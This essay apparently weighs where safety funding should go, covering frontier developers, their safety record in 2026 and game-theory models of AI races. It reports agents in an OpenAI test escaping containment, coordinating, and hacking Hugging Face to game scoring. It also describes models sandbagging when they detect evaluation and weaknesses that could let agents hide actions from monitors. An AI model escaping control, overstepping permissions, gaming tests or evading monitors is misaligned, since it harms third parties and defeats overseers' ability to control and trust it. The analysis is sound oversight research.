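All these rankings cover released models, but an intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company uses internally. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned an internal system it called Model 4, while the model Anthropic released that month was a variant of Model 3. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one released. A public ranking in November therefore compared at least one developer's second-best system with other companies' products. OpenAI's scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra also existed for weeks without appearing in any public ranking. If one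 company releases models immediately and another holds them back for six months, the first can lead every ranking even though the second has better models internally.

Models might also do worse on tests than they could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz suspects that this lowered its scores on some biology tests. If the same happened on tests of AI research, outsiders would underestimate the most capable models, which are probably also the best at telling a test from ordinary use.

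A secret project might not appear in rankings. It would still need many chips and a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies would probably notice a new site of that size. Converting an existing data centre to secret research would be much easier to hide, because the building would look the same from outside. In either case, a charitable funder would know less than the agencies.

Governments could also change the list of contenders. In December 1917 the United States government took over the railways and ran them as one system until 1920. If it did the same to AI companies, a single project would have the combined chances of several contenders, and nobody could have funded that project beforehand. Safety staff might move with their employers, but security rules could exclude foreign citizens and outside evaluators.

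Automated research may favour the developer with the most chips over the one with the best current model. A rival that is three months behind but has enough extra computing power to do research 25 per cent faster would catch up in 12 months. In the worked example of accelerating research, the leader needs about 17 months after full automation to reach ten times today's pace, so the rival would overtake it before progress is fastest. This is a reason to give Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI better chances than their current models alone would justify. But it applies only if they can automate their research, and a company with weak models might start too late for its chips to help.

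### How long the list should be

The evidence supports a list of about five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their models, and Meta and xAI mainly for their money and data centres. The first three are more likely to get there first, but there is no good reason to rank any one of them far above the other two. Chinese developers, start-ups, state projects and companies that do not exist yet also have some chance.

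Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic and OpenAI each have a 25 per cent chance of winning, Google DeepMind has a 20 per cent chance, Meta and xAI have 10 per cent each, and everyone else shares the last 10 per cent. If one developer were certain to win, safety work that lowered its risk by one percentage point would lower the total risk by the same amount. With these chances, the same work lowers the total by 0.25 points at Anthropic or OpenAI, and by 0.1 points at Meta or xAI.

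Work that several developers adopt loses much less of its value when it is unclear who will win. A method that lowered the risk by only 0.3 points at each of the five developers would lower the total by 0.27 points, slightly more than a method that was three times as effective but used only by Anthropic. If Anthropic were certain to win, the method used only there would be three times as valuable as the shared one.

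Spreading the chances also changes how a funder should divide people. Under the earlier staffing model, if all developers are equally receptive, the funder should divide 200 people in proportion to each developer's chance. That means 50 each at Anthropic and OpenAI, 40 at Google DeepMind, 20 each at Meta and xAI, and 20 for everyone else. If 20 people are too few for a complete team, the funder should instead place 40 at either Meta or xAI and none at the other. Adding a sixth company to the list would help little, because the last 10 per cent is divided among so many possibilities.

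A funder that instead waited for one developer to pull ahead before moving all its researchers there would lose time. The clearest sign would be a sudden acceleration inside the company, which outsiders would see late, and new staff would need months to become useful. Funders would benefit from estimates like METR's for all five developers, repeated every few months and covering unreleased models. They could also prefer researchers whose methods work on any developer's models, since these researchers could change employers when the ranking of developers changed.

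## What safety effort at leading developers has achieved

The value of safety work at a likely winner depends heavily on its effect there, which is *d* in the earlier calculation. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because the catastrophes the work should prevent have not happened. Outsiders can still check whether a developer provided the resources it promised, whether it used the safety methods it already had, and whether it ever gave up something valuable because of a safety problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is mixed.

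### A board seat and a fifth of the computing power

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year, as general support that OpenAI could spend on anything. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board, rather than from the research the money paid for. OpenAI was a small non-profit at the time. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November 2026, $30 million would buy about 0.002 per cent of the company, so no donor could get the same deal today.

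Karnofsky left the board in 2021. What he changed is hard to establish, because directors meet in private and nobody knows what the others would have done without him. A board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, voted with other directors to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. Directors at such a company therefore have less influence than their legal powers suggest.

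In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that was easier to check. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which would look for ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Because the pledge was based on the 2023 stock, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company added more. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI capacity, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be less than 0.2 per cent of what the company had in 2027.

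The team apparently never got even that. About six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its total never came close to 20 per cent. A New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Quartz reported that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If the New Yorker's figure is right, the team received less than OpenAI promised under either interpretation.

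Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, but later events are consistent with them. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and Sutskever also left. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to Goldman (2024). By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

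Published methods and experienced people outlasted OpenAI's Superalignment team. In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which researchers anywhere could build on, and Jan Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. The team's computing power and authority, however, depended on OpenAI's managers, who could withdraw both.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

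Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

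The policy affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company introduced tighter security and filters against questions about biological weapons for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level. The policy also affected other developers. GovAI notes that frameworks of this type became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If those laws reduce risk at every developer, they could matter more than anything the policy did inside Anthropic.

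In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the commitment to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now makes no commitment to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

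Bostrom made the same serious argument about close races. But it means the commitment lapses whenever competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. With OpenAI as close behind as it was in November 2026, Anthropic would probably not have had to pause, no matter what it found in its models.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. Outsiders can use these to criticise the company, but a critical review does not stop a training run. Anthropic had also issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May. Some of the changes may be small, but employees can't hold managers to a rule if managers can rewrite it every month.

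### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how good the agents were at hacking, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

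According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Many news reports instead described them as looking for the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than nine in ten of those active on the board at the time took part anyway.

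OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

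The company already had safety measures that might have prevented this. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes three failures to use them:

- OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
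- OpenAI tested the agents without the safeguards it applies to products. With some of those in place, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold.
- An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

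OpenAI produced the first two results itself after the incident. It had also improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the monitors it had in early July might have caught less. Even so, the incident suggests that deploying existing methods can matter more than inventing new ones. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions but covers only half of a company's work, it catches 45 per cent overall. A perfect monitor covering the same half would catch 50 per cent, whereas extending the original monitor to all of the company's work would catch 90 per cent. A donor can pay for research on better monitors, but only someone with authority inside the company can require every team to use them.

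The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without that access, investigators can establish what the agents did, but much less about how training produced that behaviour.

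California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that this incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control and that the company puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims. Despite Anthropic's reputation for caution, its Claude models also escaped from test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

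### Pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

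In a second pause, in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

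OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external hacking evaluations that summer and had stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

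These decisions are evidence against the view that no company can slow down alone and stay competitive. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested something close to that view shortly before Anthropic dropped its pledge in February. But the delays were short. At the usual pace of progress on Epoch's index, even a complete two-week halt would set a developer back only about half a point. OpenAI stopped only part of its training, and it was still near the top of the rankings in November. No leading developer is yet known to have accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders.

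OpenAI changed some of its practices during the pauses. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. It monitors all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limit is a large improvement on a week, though in July more than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message.

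Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

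### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, while calling for an industry-wide slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei made the pledge first, and Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Three months later, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has begun a narrower arrangement.

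The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then accepted less control than it had sought. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a removal.

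A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, the longest with a stated length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another that lasts six weeks. The table gives the arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
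|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no company veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Models' abilities and whether they behave as intended | Anthropic pays for the work |
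| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly undermine their developers' controls | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

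Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read internal staff messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

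The rules on publication could matter even more than access. Suppose three employees tell Apollo that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn what was left out.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. Before it signed the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak, and frightened staff are less likely to point evaluators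 to undocumented problems.

Outside evaluators' access to developers' models has already given the public information it could not otherwise have had. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic concerned a model that nobody outside the company could use. It is less clear that outside findings change developers' decisions. Evaluators can publish their disagreement with a company's judgement of its own model, but they cannot stop a release.

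### Money and staff

Independent evaluators need money from someone other than the companies they examine. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that organisations with significant commercial ties to a developer should not do this work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. Donors could help, because six people are a small team for a company worth about $2 trillion. METR also works at both companies, so donors who fund it have less need to guess which company will win.

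The companies' own spending is harder to judge. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. That averages at least $200 million a year each, twenty times what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI annually. But these are plans, and actual resources can fall far short of announced ones, as they did for the superalignment team. The value of the spending also depends on what the companies count as safety. For example, companies also have commercial reasons to pay for security against model theft.

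Head counts have the same problem. According to the film *The AI Doc*, cited by Tom's Guide, more than 20,000 people work on human-level AI and fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety, so safety specialists would make up less than 1 per cent of the workforce. But a film is a weak source for a head count, and an engineer who spends half the week maintaining monitors could be counted in either group. A fair comparison between developers would require each of them to report computing power and working hours under the same definitions.

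### Why the companies slowed down

The events of 2026 can support the conclusion that safety effort at leading developers works, since OpenAI stopped training twice and abandoned a release. They can also support the opposite conclusion, that companies fail to keep commitments under competition and slow down only after something has gone wrong in public.

The second explanation fits most of the dates. OpenAI's commitment of computing power and Anthropic's pledge to pause both failed before any public disaster had tested them. OpenAI's pauses in August and September each followed an escape by its own models. The company had much the same monitors and many of the same safety staff before July. Some of its employees saw the warning signs in late May, but the tests continued. After the incident, similar evidence led the company to halt its most important training runs.

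GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the first conclusion. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and held the model back before any customer could use it. But this was only about two months after the Hugging Face incident, when another failure would have been very embarrassing. One case is not enough to tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release if there had been no recent incident.

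The two explanations are compatible, because an incident can give safety staff authority they lacked before. OpenAI could extend its monitors quickly in August because people had already built them, and it could move engineers to safety work because others there knew what needed doing. A company without such people might have paused for two weeks and learned little. This supports the earlier argument for staying in a job where managers ignore safety advice, as long as the company and the world survive the first serious incident.

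A fast intelligence explosion might not leave time to learn this way. About seven weeks passed between the first warnings inside OpenAI in late May and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. In the worked example of accelerating research, software quality rises nearly sixfold in the seven weeks before the ninth doubling. If a company waited for an incident at that stage, its models would already be far more capable than the ones that caused the alarm while it was still extending its monitors and deciding who could stop a training run.

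## How helping the leader changes the race

Developers watch one another, so safety work at one of them can change how much risk the others take. The earlier calculation used a single term for the harm done by speeding up one developer. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can separate the effects that term combines. Its models support helping a leader that is well ahead and would use its lead to be careful, but in some of them, making one company safer leaves everybody worse off.

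### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

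A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by 0.01, so it loses an average of 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5.

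Both teams therefore accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If both were completely safe, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would double. But neither team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, because a team that became safer alone would lose too many races. This situation is called a Nash equilibrium. With *n* teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

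The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, with µ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Knowledge raises it too, because a team that learns it is weak can compensate by cutting precautions, and a leader that learns it has a close rival has to cut them too. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

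### How a lead pays for safety

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could draw level only by dropping all precautions, and would then be certain to cause a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the rival minds losing less and will take less risk to prevent it.

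This supports helping the leader. With enmity at 1, adding 0.1 to the leader's capability lowers the risk from 70 to 60 per cent, while adding it to the rival's raises the risk to 80 per cent. Reducing how much safety slows development would lower the risk more. If a new method halved the speed lost for each unit of safety, the original lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent.

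But help can alarm rivals. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If help raises the lead to 0.4 but frightens the rival and raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. If a funder publicly argues for making one company win because it will dominate everyone else, that company's rivals have good reason to be frightened.

The model gives no strong reason to keep evaluators' findings from the public, although its findings about knowledge seem to count against public rankings and outside estimates of how far a company has automated its research. Developers can't go back to knowing nothing about themselves, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns of the table. In those columns, publication makes no difference to the risk when enmity is 1 and lowers it when enmity is 0.5, though publication can raise the risk when enmity is high and µ is larger.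 Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust.

### Whether to start at all

The teams in that model can't choose not to race. Conitzer, a game theorist, considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each process does expected damage *r* to each player. (This *r* is unrelated to the returns to research effort.) The table gives one player's payoff, first if the risks from two processes add up and then if a second process adds no risk.

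| Who starts | Risks add up | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | Risks do not add up | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | −1/2 | −2 | 1 − *r* | −1/2 |
| Only this player | 1 − *r* | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1 − *r* | −1/2 |
| Only the other player | −*r* | −3/4 | −3/2 | −*r* | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add up and *r* is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting is better whatever the other player does, because it yields −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other starts, and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Yet both players would prefer neither starting to both starting. If *r* is 3/2, starting leaves a player 1/2 worse off whatever the other does, so restraint is the dominant strategy and no agreement is necessary. Conitzer, who attended a workshop on the subject in October 2026, thinks most people there would have put *r* much higher still.

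If self-improvement either always ended in catastrophe or never did, and nobody knew which, a second player starting it would add no risk. With *r* at 3/2, the game is then a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best to copy the other. A player should hold back if the other does, but once the other has started, the risk is already there and the player may as well take the benefit.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each might if the other already had. He suggests they could start lighting large candles because they had always lit tiny ones safely, and then only large ones were on sale. Similarly, developers used to pressing ahead with weaker AI may press ahead with self-improvement out of habit.

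He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. When *r* is 3/2, the game is a Stag Hunt if the second process adds less than two-thirds as much risk as the first. If it adds more, restraint is best whatever the other player does.

### When safety work makes both players start

Safety work lowers *r*, which can leave both players worse off. Suppose the risks add up and *r* is 3/2, so neither player starts and both get 0. If researchers then halve *r* to 3/4, both start and each gets −1/2. Researchers would have to halve *r* again, to 3/8, for each player to get 1/4 and be better off than under restraint.

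Helping only one company can do similar harm. Suppose the total damage is that of the riskier process, not the sum of the two. Companies A and B both have an *r* of 3/2 and are holding back. A funder helps A lower its *r* to 3/4, and A starts. B now faces damage of 3/4 even if it holds back. If B starts too, the damage rises to 3/2 but B gains 1, so B starts, and both companies end up with −1/2 instead of 0. If B had received the same method, both would have started with damage of only 3/4, and each would have ended up with 1/4. This is a reason to give a safety method to every serious contender, even if the leader is most likely to win.

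The best reply is that these companies are not holding back. If both would start anyway, halving the risk for both can only help. In the Stag Hunt, it raises each player's payoff from −1/2 to 1/4. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this reply, since the leading developers have paused for weeks at a time and then resumed. The reply would be weaker if a slowdown agreement were in force and a new safety method gave companies an excuse to leave it.

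Developers also act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true value. A company that puts *r* at 1/4 will start even if the true figure is 3/2. Research that demonstrates a danger can therefore encourage restraint, while research that partly fixes the danger may encourage companies to go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. More safety staff at the leader would do little to make the other developers more cautious.

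Conitzer warns that some attempts to start recursive self-improvement will fizzle out, and that companies may automate their research so gradually that they never face a definite decision to start it. He points out that people could create such a decision by agreeing on a clear red line.

### Safety work that improves the product

Safety work can make a product better, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model it always slows a team down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers including Paul Christiano helped develop the method as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 led Google to rush out its own chatbot.

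Defenders of this work can answer that companies had obvious commercial reasons to invent something similar. If companies would have done so six months later, the safety researchers brought the chatbot race forward by at most six months. The method also made models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so it improved safety somewhat.

Speeding up the leader can shorten its lead as well as everyone's time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would automate its research in month 24 and its rival in month 27. A safety method improves the leader's product, and the extra revenue lets it finish in month 22. Investors see how much money there is to make and give the rival enough to finish in month 24. The lead has fallen from three months to two, and the rest of the world has two months less to prepare. The method lowers the overall risk only if it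 reduces risk by more than these changes raise it.

Prestige can have the same effect without any technical progress. A company with a reputation for safety can hire people who would refuse to work for its competitors, and it may have an easier time persuading customers and regulators. Even a critical outside evaluator can add to that reputation simply by being involved.

Funders can partly avoid the problem by choosing work with little commercial value. Monitoring a company's internal agents or auditing a model for hidden loyalties is unlikely to attract many customers. But a careless leader is the least willing to accept such work.

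A longer lead also helps only if the leader uses it for safety. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead, so a longer lead would at least remove that reason not to pause. But a company could just as well use the extra months to release another product. Before helping a company get further ahead, a funder would want it to commit publicly to using the time for safety, and would want outsiders to be able to check that it did.

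### Why a race between states may defeat its own purpose

Governments make a similar argument on a larger scale when they say that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this argument's premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They argue that if both premises are true, the race is too dangerous to enter.

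If a rival expects to lose its independence, it has reason to attack or sabotage the project before the project succeeds. If nobody attacks, the AI still has to improve extremely fast to get decisively ahead of other AI systems, which leaves very little time to learn how to control it. And if the project keeps control of the AI, the few people in charge gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

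*Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does best to race whatever the other does. It objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a state can't treat the opponent's choice as fixed. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers change the game, so that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt.

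In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p* expects 10*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, states could cooperate even if they could verify each other's promises only poorly.

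This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a state that raced alone got 9 and two racing states got 5 each, *p* would have to exceed 83 per cent. A government that expects to control its AI and trusts its own institutions may well see the payoffs this way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would race because it thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance of China getting there first, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement that brought the 20 per cent chance below 10 per cent could change its decision.

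*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a choice between racing and pausing, and argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium. Its variables include the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled AI.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is aimed at people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage could reject it and still want to race. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, answers that such a race could leave both sides in a tense stand-off like the Cold War, with better weapons and no winner. As of early 2025, he saw little sign that China was trying to build AI for world domination, and he warned that an American project to win the race might provoke one.

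Paying for safety researchers at a company is much less provocative than a national project, and no state would go to war over it. But the funding becomes more like a national project if it makes the company significantly more powerful or ties it to one government. The funder is then adding to the advantage that rivals fear, even if the money was meant for safety.

### One Western project or several

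Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less risk. In the version of their model where no team knows its own capability or any other team's, three teams with enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1 face a 33 per cent risk. If two of them merge, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger alarms the remaining team and raises enmity to 0.75, the risk returns to 33 per cent.

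Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the AGI projects of companies in the United States and its allies. A merger would largely end the race between them, and their combined chips might give the merged project a bigger lead over China, which it could use to slow down at a dangerous stage. However, China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's model. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project down. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult.

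Having several competing companies is not always worse for safety than having a single project. Competitors have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, and may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could also restrain the race without the companies merging. A single project would be easier to protect in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target.

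Forethought's best guess is that merging projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power too much. Forethought calls this very uncertain, and it depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a large concentration of power to reduce the number of projects that could lose control of their AI.

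Some designs fall between these options. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let several private companies adapt and sell them. Companies could also stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Another proposal would limit the leader's lead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one.

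A merger that included China would avoid provoking it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments, though Forethought says most of the series is unfinished work it does not plan to continue.

### What openness does to the race

Developers could also share their research without merging. In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argues that this would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. The leader then has less time to spare for safety.

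Sharing could also reduce hostility. Developers who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry. Bostrom suggests that competitors could own shares in one another, do joint research or pledge to cooperate. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if sharing halves both the lead and the hostility, the two effects cancel out and the leader's safety does not change.

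The main argument for openness is that it keeps advanced AI out of the hands of a small group. Elon Musk gave this reason when he helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Bostrom accepts that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But Bostrom doubts that having many AI systems would keep any one of them under control. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among humans did little for the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

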